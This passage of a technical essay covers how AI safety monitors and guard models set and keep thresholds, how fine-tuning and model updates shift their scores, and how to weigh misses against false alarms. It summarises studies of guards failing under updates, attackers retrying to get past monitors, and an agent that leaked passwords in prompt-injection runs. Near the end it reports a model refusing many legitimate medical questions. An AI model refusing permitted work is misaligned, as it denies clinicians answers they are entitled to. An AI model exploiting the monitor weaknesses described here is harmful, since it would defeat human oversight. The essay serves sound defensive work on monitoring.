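Raising the harmful share from 10% to 50% adds 2.2 to the last term. If the model learns the new mix exactly, the same text that used to score 0.50 now scores 0.90.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, has a different effect because the reward depends on the verdict, not its probability. Suppose that 70% of the cases the model can't tell apart are harmful, and that each correct verdict earns 1 point. A model that answers "unsafe" 70% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while one that always answers "unsafe" earns 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of "unsafe" towards 1, whereas training with cross-entropy would settle at 0.70. Preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, has a similar effect because it widens the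 gap between the two answers' probabilities. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits these effects but doesn't remove them.

### An update that doubles the log-odds

Suppose an update doubles every case's log-odds and then adds 1:

| Old score | Old log-odds | New log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.39 | −1.77 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
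| 0.65 | 0.62 | 2.24 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 5.39 | 0.9955 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 10.19 | 0.99996 |

Suppose fine-tuning doubles a monitor's log-odds and adds 1. A threshold of 0.90 corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, which the new monitor reaches on cases whose old log-odds were (2.20 − 1) / 2 = 0.60, equivalent to a score of about 0.65. If the threshold stays at 0.90, the new monitor flags everything the old one scored above 0.65. If 1% of harmless requests used to score above 0.90 and 4% above 0.65, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4%. On a million daily requests, that is about 30,000 extra false alarms.

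The update would pass a test that measures only AUROC, because the cases keep their order. The operator can restore every old decision by moving the threshold to 0.9955.

### General-purpose models before and after post-training

Most research on how training affects calibration concerns general-purpose models that answer multiple-choice questions. Developers pre-train these models to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then post-train them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large pre-trained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the format was right. A year later, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards.

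*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback still hurt calibration, even when they improve accuracy. This is partly due to the chat format, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports expected calibration errors of 14% to 20% for models after preference training. These models tended to put nearly all their probability on one option, whether or not it was right.

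Fine-tuning a chat model into a guard may undo some of the damage that post-training did to its probabilities. Cross-entropy on labelled safety cases rewards good probabilities, at least on cases like those in the training data, and the guards in Hu's comparison were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models.

Comparisons between released guards don't show how fine-tuning changes scores, because the guards differ in too many other ways. In tests by Lek and colleagues, ShieldGemma's expected calibration error (ECE) was 19.8% with 2 billion parameters, 11.9% with 9 billion and 16.1% with 27 billion. Llama Guard 4 had a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3, but it is also a larger model.

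### Monitors before and after fine-tuning

Chegini and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 safety cases, going through the data three times, and tested it before and after on the same nine sets:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, direct | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy, reasoning | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| AUROC, direct | 0.882 | 0.884 |
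| AUROC, reasoning | 0.852 | 0.855 |
| Recall at 1% false positives, direct | 31.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning | 29.5% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning hardly changed AUROC in either mode. But at a 1% budget, recall rose by 8.2 percentage points when the model answered directly and fell by 15.7 points when it reasoned first. Fine-tuning had reordered the highest-scoring cases, which has little effect on AUROC.

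Fine-tuning also shifted the direct scores relative to the default threshold of 0.5. On OpenAI's moderation set, direct accuracy fell from 75.8% to 66.6% while AUROC rose from 0.928 to 0.950. The fine-tuned model ranked the cases better, but anyone who judged it only by its verdicts at that threshold would have rejected it.

Every training example included written reasoning. The model may have learned to give a near-certain verdict after writing an argument, which would explain why only the reasoning mode lost recall. However, training with reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Lynx-8B, the hallucination detector fine-tuned from Llama, had higher recall than the original model at a 1% budget, by 14.5 points with reasoning and 17.5 without. Each comparison involves only one fine-tuned model, so it is hard to say how much the results would differ with a second training run.

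A much smaller amount of training can also upset the balance between the two errors. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) simulated a wave of disinformation that Llama Guard 3 often missed. They fine-tuned the guard on 480 labelled items from that traffic, in five runs with different random seeds. Recall rose by 6.3 percentage points on average, but in four of the five runs the guard blocked more harmless items than the limit set beforehand.

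Sandoval and Topcu repaired this with a small correction layer that uses the guard's internal activations to estimate whether its verdict is wrong, and reverses the verdict if so. After they refitted the layer on 300 fresh labels, all five runs met the standard, with an average recall of 79.2% and 3.3% of harmless items blocked. Raising the threshold would have been a simpler way to reduce the blocking, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain in recall would have remained.

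Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, report far worse damage from harmless data. They fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts. They searched the outputs for words that indicate a refusal:

| Guard model | "Refusals" before | "Refusals" after |
|---|---|---|
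| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B) | 85% | 0% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 35% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 5% | 15% |

The measure suits chatbots better than guards, which are supposed to output a label, not refuse. By this measure, the unmodified Llama Guard 3 fails on 95% of harmful prompts, and fine-tuning improves it. Granite Guardian's result is also suspicious, because after fine-tuning the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero, as were several related measures. This could mean the run failed numerically. The evidence on WildGuard is better. On four public sets of harmful prompts, its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

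Alpaca contains no safety verdicts, so fine-tuning a guard on it teaches the guard to chat. An operator adapting a guard would normally use labelled cases. Still, a guard trained to chat may give both label tokens very little probability, which is another reason to log their combined probability.

Hossain and colleagues didn't measure label-token probabilities, and Sandoval and Topcu compared verdicts rather than probabilities. No published study seems to have measured label-token calibration before and after an ordinary guard update. *Guarding the Meaning* comes closest. It found that training on paraphrases improved calibration, but the training was meant to make scores consistent, not to teach the guard new policies or attacks.

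### What real model updates do to a frozen threshold

The evidence is better for probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. A company can train a probe once, fix its threshold, and later replace the model it reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of this replacement using public models from several families. They trained each probe on the old version of a model and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same prompts through the new version without changing the probe or the threshold.

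Some of their results, where "base" means pre-trained only and "instruct" means trained to follow instructions:

| Update | False positives, new ÷ old | Recall, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
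| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last stage of post-training | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages because it is itself an average over many random splits of the data.) In the last row, false positives nearly vanished, but the monitor missed about 63% of harmful prompts instead of 26%. This change is more dangerous because nobody complains when a monitor flags too little. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 of the main comparisons.

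In the first part of the study, nearly all the comparisons were between a base model and its instruct version, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine. In the second part, which mostly updated models that already followed instructions, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The later stages of post-training barely changed the rate. But the two parts also used different data and prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference between them. In a few pairs, the new release also came with a different chat template or default system text, and the study can't separate the effect of that text from that of the new weights.

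Fine-tuning did most of its damage by stretching and shifting the scores, as in the worked example. Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores of the harmless prompts to have the mean and spread of the new scores, then calculated how many would pass the threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 cases. Of the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than that factor, stretching and shifting accounted for 17, and shifting alone accounted for 9. The calculation uses the new scores, so it can only describe the change after it has happened, but it suggests that a new threshold can repair most of the damage.

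In the first nine comparisons, Shire and Kim reset the threshold on stored harmless prompts, which returned the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. For Mistral in the first row, this lowered recall from 79.1% to 35.1%, below the 39.6% before the update, so the earlier increase had come entirely from a looser operating point.

These numbers don't transfer directly to guard models. A frozen probe is applied to activations it wasn't trained on, whereas fine-tuning a guard changes its activations and label probabilities together. Keeping an old threshold on new scores is a problem in both cases, but the typical size of the change may be quite different.

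Adding artificial noise to imitate a model update gives weaker evidence than testing a real update. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a separate toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text, and then added noise to the embeddings. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance, while the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Its ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the highest noise level. Average confidence would therefore have been a poor way to detect that the classifier had stopped working.

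Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that caused the collapse as about 2% of an embedding's length, but their formula for random noise makes it about 60%. The formula adds noise independently to each of roughly 900 numbers. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √900 = 0.6, on an embedding of length 1. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently from random noise, and real updates did behave differently in Shire and Kim's tests.

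The two studies' findings on instruction tuning also differ. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that it makes toxic and harmless text harder to separate, but they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruct model of 4 billion, so size could explain the result. When Shire and Kim retrained their probes on instruct models, the probes separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than on the base models.

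### Adapters, quantisation and hardware

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Even a small adapter can change a monitor's scores a lot. Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral-7B on different data and checked a frozen probe at each of several layers. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related conversations, it was 21 times the target. Training on safety data may therefore be the update that most needs a new threshold, although this test covered only one model.

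Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that 4-bit quantisation alone harmed frozen probes less than QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still there but in a different form. The operator still has to test whether quantisation moves a guard's label probabilities enough to matter, ideally on the exact compressed version they will run.

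Changing hardware seems to matter much less. Shire and Kim ran the same weights on two generations of graphics chips. The activations differed slightly at 16 of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate stayed within 0.3% of its original value.

### Training with calibration in mind

Label smoothing counters the endless widening of the log-odds. The developer sets the target for the correct label to, say, 0.95 instead of 1. Cross-entropy is then lowest at log-odds of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9, and higher log-odds increase the loss. But *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that scaling the temperature after training often works better than label smoothing and similar techniques. Its own method trains with two objectives at once, one that discourages overconfidence and one that preserves task performance.

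*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* adds a round of fine-tuning after preference training, which reduced the ECE to between 2.4% and 6.5%, depending on the model and the type of preference training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the original pre-trained model as the reference for how confident the finished model should be. This could be a problem for a guard, because the pre-trained model may be bad at judging safety.

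Another approach limits how much fine-tuning changes the model. Hossain and colleagues penalized changes to activations along the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With this penalty, Granite Guardian kept a "refusal" rate of 75%, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning. The penalty protects the ranking more than the probabilities, so the operator would still have to check the threshold.

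### How to update a monitor

An operator needs a fixed reference set of harmless and harmful cases, with the old monitor's log-odds for each. None of these cases should appear in the training data, or the new monitor will look better than it is. The operator runs the new monitor on the same cases and first checks what kind of change fine-tuning has made to the scores.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, offer a useful way to sort these changes. They studied language models that grade research proposals, replacing each model with a newer version from the same family. Adapted to a monitor, their three types of change look like this:

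| What changed | Sign in the reference set | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The starting point of the scale | Scores move but cases keep their order | Reset the threshold |
| The order of cases | Many pairs of cases swap places | Score the cases again with the new version |
| The resolution | Scores pile up on a few values | Don't deploy it in this form |

In one of Zhang and Yang's examples, the average grade became more lenient between versions 3.1 and 3.2 of Mistral-Small. A bigger problem, which the average alone would not reveal, was that the new version gave 93% of proposals the same grade, so 59% of the selected top 30% changed. It still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in grades. Zhang and Yang suggest that about 200 calls to the model are enough to identify the type of change. That may be true for grades,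 but 200 calls are far too few to set a strict false-positive rate.

Next, the operator compares quantiles of the harmless scores. Suppose the median log-odds went from −4.0 with the old monitor to −7.0 with the new one, and the 99th percentile went from 2.2 to 5.4. The distance between the two quantiles doubled from 6.2 to 12.4, so the scores stretched by a factor of 2. Doubling the old median gives −8.0, and the new median is −7.0, so the scores also shifted up by 1. This is the update in the worked example. The operator can check other quantiles to see whether the same straight line fits them. Individual cases can change rank even when the fit is perfect, so the operator should also compare the scores case by case.

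With a budget of 1%, the new threshold is the new 99th percentile, or log-odds of 5.4. Counting flags on stored harmless prompts is also a good way to detect changes in the false-positive rate after future updates. In Shire and Kim's first set of comparisons, across all the layers they tested, this method detected 94% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC detected 2% of those changes.

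The reference set has to be large for this to work at strict budgets. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless cases:

n ≈ 4 / (r² · p)

Here *p* is the target false-positive rate and *r* is the relative error the operator will accept, with about 95% confidence. An operator needs 6,400 harmless cases to estimate a rate of 1% to within a quarter of its value, and 64,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

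If reviewers or other programs read the score as a probability, the operator also refits the temperature on labelled cases. Temperature alone can't undo the shift of 1 in the example, so the operator has to fit an offset as well. The operator also has to convert the threshold along with the scores.

The last step is to compare recall, with each version at its own threshold for the same budget. Suppose the old monitor catches 320 of 400 harmful cases and the new one catches 308, missing 30 that the old one caught and catching 18 that the old one missed. The two then disagree on 48 cases. If the versions were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about √48, or 7, between the 30 and the 18. The actual difference of 12 suggests that the new version may be worse but doesn't prove it. Reading the 30 newly missed cases is often more informative, since they may all belong to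 one category of harm.

Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, keeps these two jobs separate. The method converts each release's raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.5 a rate of 0.1%, so teams can keep the same thresholds from one release to the next. In a test on credit-card fraud, the threshold for a 1% rate flagged 1.02% of legitimate transactions held out from the conversion. The conversion needs only harmless cases, so it would still give the right false-positive rates for a detector that had lost most of its recall, and only the separate comparison of recall would stop that detector's release.

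## Where should the threshold go when a miss and a false alarm cost different amounts?

The best threshold is the probability of harm at which flagging a case and letting it through have the same expected cost. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, that probability is about one in a thousand, so the monitor should flag many cases that are almost certainly harmless. To use this rule, an operator needs probabilities that are accurate on real traffic and has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Operators who can't decide this often set a false-alarm budget instead, though any budget implies an answer.

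### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so it costs (1 − p)·C_FP on average. Letting the case through costs p·C_FN on average. Flagging is at least as good when

p·C_FN ≥ (1 − p)·C_FP

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard form of this rule, which is central to cost-sensitive classification. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Among cases exactly at that last threshold, the operator blocks 1,000 harmless ones for each harmful one.

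The costs need not be money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness, but the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm have to be in the same unit. For a monitor, one false alarm is a convenient unit, because the operator then only has to decide how many harmless requests they would block to stop one harmful one.

The derivation above assumes that correct decisions have no cost. Elkan's general version lets them have costs, so C_FN becomes the cost of letting a harmful case through minus the cost of blocking it. The cost of a miss is therefore only the harm that blocking would have prevented. That cost is small if the person can find the same answer in a library, however dangerous the answer is. The cost of a false alarm is also lower if the user can reword the question and get help a minute later.

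Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The cost table for a well-known set of German loan data assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 5 to lending to one who defaults. The 1 is a missed profit and the 5 is lost money, so the table's totals don't match any real change in the bank's assets. Correcting the table doesn't change the threshold, which is a 1/6 probability of default, because the threshold depends only on the difference in cost between the two actions for the same customer. But an operator who wants to report how much harm a monitor prevented in total has to measure every cost from the same starting point.

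### Correcting for the base rate

The rule needs the probability of harm in real traffic. If developers calibrated the monitor on data that is half harmful, the operator first has to add ln(b / (1 − b)) to its log-odds, as before, where *b* is the real base rate. With *q* for the score on the balanced data, the same correction in terms of odds is

p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) · b / (1 − b)

The cost rule in terms of odds is p / (1 − p) ≥ C_FP / C_FN, so the operator should flag when

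q / (1 − q) ≥ (C_FP / C_FN) · (1 − b) / b

or, as a threshold on the balanced score itself,

q ≥ C_FP·(1 − b) / (C_FP·(1 − b) + C_FN·b)

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and one case in 10,000 is harmful. The right-hand side of the odds formula is then 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10, which corresponds to a balanced score of 0.91. A threshold of 0.001 on the true probability is therefore equivalent to a threshold of 0.91 on the balanced score. An operator who applied 0.001 to the balanced score by mistake would block requests with a chance of being harmful as low as one in ten million.

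The threshold on the balanced score for other base rates and costs:

| Share of cases that are harmful | Miss = 10 false alarms | Miss = 100 | Miss = 1,000 | Miss = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9990 | 0.990 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9990 | 0.990 | 0.91 |
| *Threshold on the true probability* | *0.09* | *0.01* | *0.001* | *0.0001* |

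When harm is rare, only the product of the base rate and the cost ratio matters, so the same values recur along the diagonals. Making attacks ten times rarer has the same effect as making each one ten times less harmful. An operator who doesn't know the base rate to within a factor of ten therefore gains little from debating whether a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms or 3,000.

The table also shows that when one case in 10,000 is harmful, the default threshold of 0.5 on a balanced score is right only if a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

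Some formulas apply the costs to error rates instead of cases, which can cause large mistakes. *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* (Li, Tong and Li, 2020) multiplies each error rate by its cost and adds the two. *DefenSee* (2025), a defence against attacks that combine images and text, searches a grid of thresholds for the lowest cost-weighted combination of attack success rate and false refusal rate. Weights on error rates have to include the base rate. In the worked example, the miss rate should get a tenth of the weight of the false-positive rate. An operator who gave it 1,000 times the weight would be treating one miss as equal to ten million false alarms.

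### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula gives the wrong threshold if the monitor is overconfident, as most are. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate when the probabilities are poor. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), points out that an operator can still find a good threshold by searching on labelled data, but has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the base rate change. With calibrated scores, the operator only has to recalculate the threshold from the formula.

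*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that scores don't have to be calibrated everywhere. It is enough that cases above the threshold are harmful more often than the threshold implies, and cases below it less often. If the base rate is uncertain, the scores need to be calibrated over the whole range where the threshold might lie. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, that range is 0.50 to 0.99 on the balanced score. Errors that stay between 0.01 and 0.40 then can't change a decision, while an error near 0.95 could.

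The search on labelled data needs no probabilities at all. Take a monitor with three candidate thresholds and a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. The monitor catches 60% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 80% at 1% and 90% at 5%. The total daily cost, counted in false alarms, is:

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Miss = 100 | Miss = 1,000 | Miss = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
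| High | 1,000 | 40 | **5,000** | 41,000 | 401,000 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 20 | 12,000 | **30,000** | 210,000 |
| Low | 50,000 | 10 | 51,000 | 60,000 | **150,000** |

Each threshold is the cheapest at one of the three prices. The operator still needs an estimate of the base rate of attacks in real traffic, because attacks almost certainly make up a larger share of the test set.

### Setting a budget instead

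Many people refuse to assign costs to misses and false alarms. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, call doing so "sometimes difficult or immoral", and Li and colleagues give the example of telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. The usual alternative, the Neyman-Pearson approach, sets a limit on false alarms and maximises recall within it by choosing the lowest threshold that the limit allows.

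An operator can also do the reverse and fix recall, say at 99% for requests about weapons, then minimise false alarms. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) describes both versions in medical screening, where doctors can't easily put a number on a patient's anxiety or pain.

Setting a budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the operator of the monitor above sets a budget of 1%, which gives the middle threshold. This threshold catches 20 more attacks than the high one but raises 9,000 more false alarms, or 450 per extra attack caught. The low threshold would catch another 10 attacks but raise another 40,000 false alarms, or 4,000 per extra attack. Choosing the middle threshold therefore makes sense only if a miss is between 450 and 4,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

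With many thresholds the range narrows to a single number. If *s* is the slope of the ROC curve at the operating point, meaning the gain in recall per unit of extra false-positive rate, then

implied C_FN / C_FP = (1 − b) / (b·s)

The slope is the density of harmful scores at the threshold divided by the density of harmless ones. Huang uses this ratio as the exchange rate between the two kinds of accuracy. If one case in 10,000 is harmful and the slope is 10, the budget implies that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

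Li and colleagues note that, given perfect knowledge of the population, budgets and cost ratios correspond one to one and lead to the same classifier. They add that people often choose costs by trying many pairs and keeping the one whose error rate comes just under a target. Costs chosen this way are set by an error budget. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, deliberately convert limits on several kinds of error into a cost-based problem that existing methods can solve. This could suit a monitor with a separate limit for each category of harm.

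The 1% budget implies a different trade-off between misses and false alarms when attacks become more or less common. If attacks became ten times rarer and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the budget would imply that one miss is as bad as somewhere between 4,500 and 40,000 false alarms, even though nobody had changed their mind about how bad a miss is.

The two methods ask different things of an overseer, such as a safety team or a regulator:

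| | Cost rule | False-alarm budget |
|---|---|---|
| Value judgment | How many false alarms one miss is worth | How many harmless cases the monitor may flag |
| Base rate | Needed | Not needed |
| Scores | Calibrated near the threshold | Correctly ordered |
| Labelled cases needed to set it | Harmful and harmless | Harmless only |
| Attacks become ten times as common | Threshold on the balanced score falls | Threshold stays |
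| Monitor improves | Either error can fall | Recall rises, false alarms stay at the limit |

A false-alarm budget is easier to check than a price on misses because an auditor can count flags on harmless cases, though a finite sample leaves some doubt about the true rate. The price is easier to debate, since it shows how much weight the operator gives to a miss. An overseer could ask the operator to set a budget and report the price it implies. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* presents both formulations for monitors of AI agents and uses the budget, since its experiments didn't measure the cost of a wrongful block.

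Other ways of choosing a threshold don't state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. One common convention, which Feng and colleagues mention, sets the cost ratio equal to the ratio of harmless to harmful cases. With one attack in 10,000 cases, this treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, regardless of how much damage an attack does. The default threshold on a balanced score implies the same ratio. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) picks thresholds by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. This also implies a cost ratio, which depends on the mix of prompts in the test set.

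### Hu's cost map

Hu applied this kind of calculation to the general-purpose models in the Safety-Flag benchmark. With λ for the cost of a miss in false alarms, the average cost per case is

cost = (1 − b)·(false-positive rate) + b·λ·(miss rate)

The cheapest model for each combination of base rate and price was:

| Cost of a miss (λ) | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
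| 1 | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 5 | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 10 | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma-2-9B |

Hu concludes that no single moderator is best for every deployment. OLMo-2-7B, which rarely flags anything, does best when harm is uncommon and misses do little damage, while Gemma-2-9B, which has the lowest miss rate of the three, does best when harm is common and misses do a lot of damage.

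The conclusion is right, but two of the three winning models cost more than using no model. Flagging nothing costs b·λ per case, which is less than OLMo-2-7B costs in all five cells it wins. With 1% harmful content and λ = 10, for example, flagging nothing costs 0.100 per case and OLMo-2-7B costs 0.151. In the only cell Gemma-2-9B wins, it costs 0.511 and flagging everything costs 0.500. The map also leaves out gpt-4.1-mini, which Hu tested for reference. It would cost less than OLMo-2-7B in all five cells, and in the example above it costs 0.081, which is also less than flagging nothing.

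A bigger limitation is again that every model in the map uses the default threshold. A model that isn't the best in a cell might become the best there if the operator adjusted its threshold to suit the costs.

Real traffic may also lie far outside the map, which stops at 1% harmful content and λ = 10. Flags as a group are worth their cost only if

precision ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

which is the cost rule again, with precision in place of the probability for one case. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, Qwen2.5-32B at its default threshold would be better than no monitor only if a miss cost more than about 2,000 false alarms.

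### What a miss costs

Treating every miss as equally bad is a crude simplification, because missing an insult does far less harm than missing help with a weapon. Elkan lets costs vary from case to case, using card payments as an example. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20. Approving an honest payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

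A monitor that gives a probability p_k for each category of harm allows the same approach. If C_k is the cost of a miss in category *k*, and each case belongs to at most one category, the operator flags when

Σ p_k·C_k ≥ (1 − Σ p_k)·C_FP

Suppose missing an insult is as bad as 2 false alarms, and missing a request for help with a weapon is as bad as 100,000. If a request has a 30% chance of being an insult, letting it through has an expected harm of 0.6 false alarms, compared with 0.7 for flagging it, so the monitor lets it through. If a request has a 0.1% chance of seeking help with a weapon, letting it through has an expected harm of 100 false alarms, so the monitor flags it. A single score for "harmful" would rank these two requests in the wrong order.

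Existing monitors don't reliably miss a smaller share of harmful content where the stakes are higher. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of supervision systems with 100 harmful examples per category, Llama Guard 4 detected 86% of the cyber examples and 77% of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The gap is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of better detection for weapons. A separate threshold for each category would let an operator lower the one for weapons without blocking more borderline jokes.

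It also matters whether an error can be reversed. A user can appeal a wrongful block, but, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out, nobody can recall leaked data. In one of the benchmark's examples, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 comes too late to prevent the harm, so it is closer to a miss than a catch. In prompt-injection runs, the median window between the first harmful commitment and its completion was only two messages. An operator may want a lower threshold for actions that can't be undone, like sending or deleting, than for actions like drafting.

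People who attack a system can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past a monitor, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. With a 1% chance per attempt, that would fall to about 10%. Real attempts by one person are not independent, but the example shows why blocking a single request from a determined attacker prevents less harm than the full C_FN. Repeated attempts also help the operator. At the 10% rate, ten attempts would produce about nine flags on one account, and the operator can act on that pattern. Against such an attacker, a rule about accounts may help more than a lower threshold on each request.

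### What a false alarm costs, and to whom

A false alarm that blocks a user can cause anything from mild annoyance to the loss of a day's work. The harm is greater with agents, because one block in the middle of a long task can waste all the steps before it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that if each of ten independent steps has a 5% false-positive rate, 40% of harmless tasks trigger an alarm. An agent's monitor should therefore have a limit on false alarms per task, because the interrupted task is what affects users.

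If flags go to reviewers, each one uses up staff time. At two minutes per case, the 10,000 daily false alarms in the example above would take about 330 hours a day to read. The cost also isn't constant. The first few hundred cases may fit into the working day of a team that is already there, while later ones wait in a queue and may get no review at all. A budget describes this situation better than a price does, because the team's capacity is a real limit. (Sending a case to review is really a third option beside blocking and passing, with its own cost.)

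The harder problem is that false alarms are concentrated in some topics. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless requests concern biology, and the monitor flags 40% of these but only 0.2% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is just under 1%, which meets a 1% limit, yet about four out of five wrongly flagged requests concern biology.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a concentration of this kind. The model refused 17% of questions from a set of medical exams. Basic science accounted for 92% of those refusals, but 45% of the questions the model answered. The model also refused 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases. Every one of those refusals was an empty response, which is consistent with a filter that acts before the model writes anything. Three other models, including two older versions of Claude, refused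 none of these cases.

Okonkwo and colleagues then reran the 1,115 refused cases with a more neutral prompt. The model again refused 99.7% of the cases from a collection dominated by severe metabolic disorders in children, but only 49% of the cases from another collection. The cases it answered in that second collection were nearly all autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the case counts match the second run. So a doctor's chance of getting an answer depended heavily on the specialty, and an average refusal rate would not show this.

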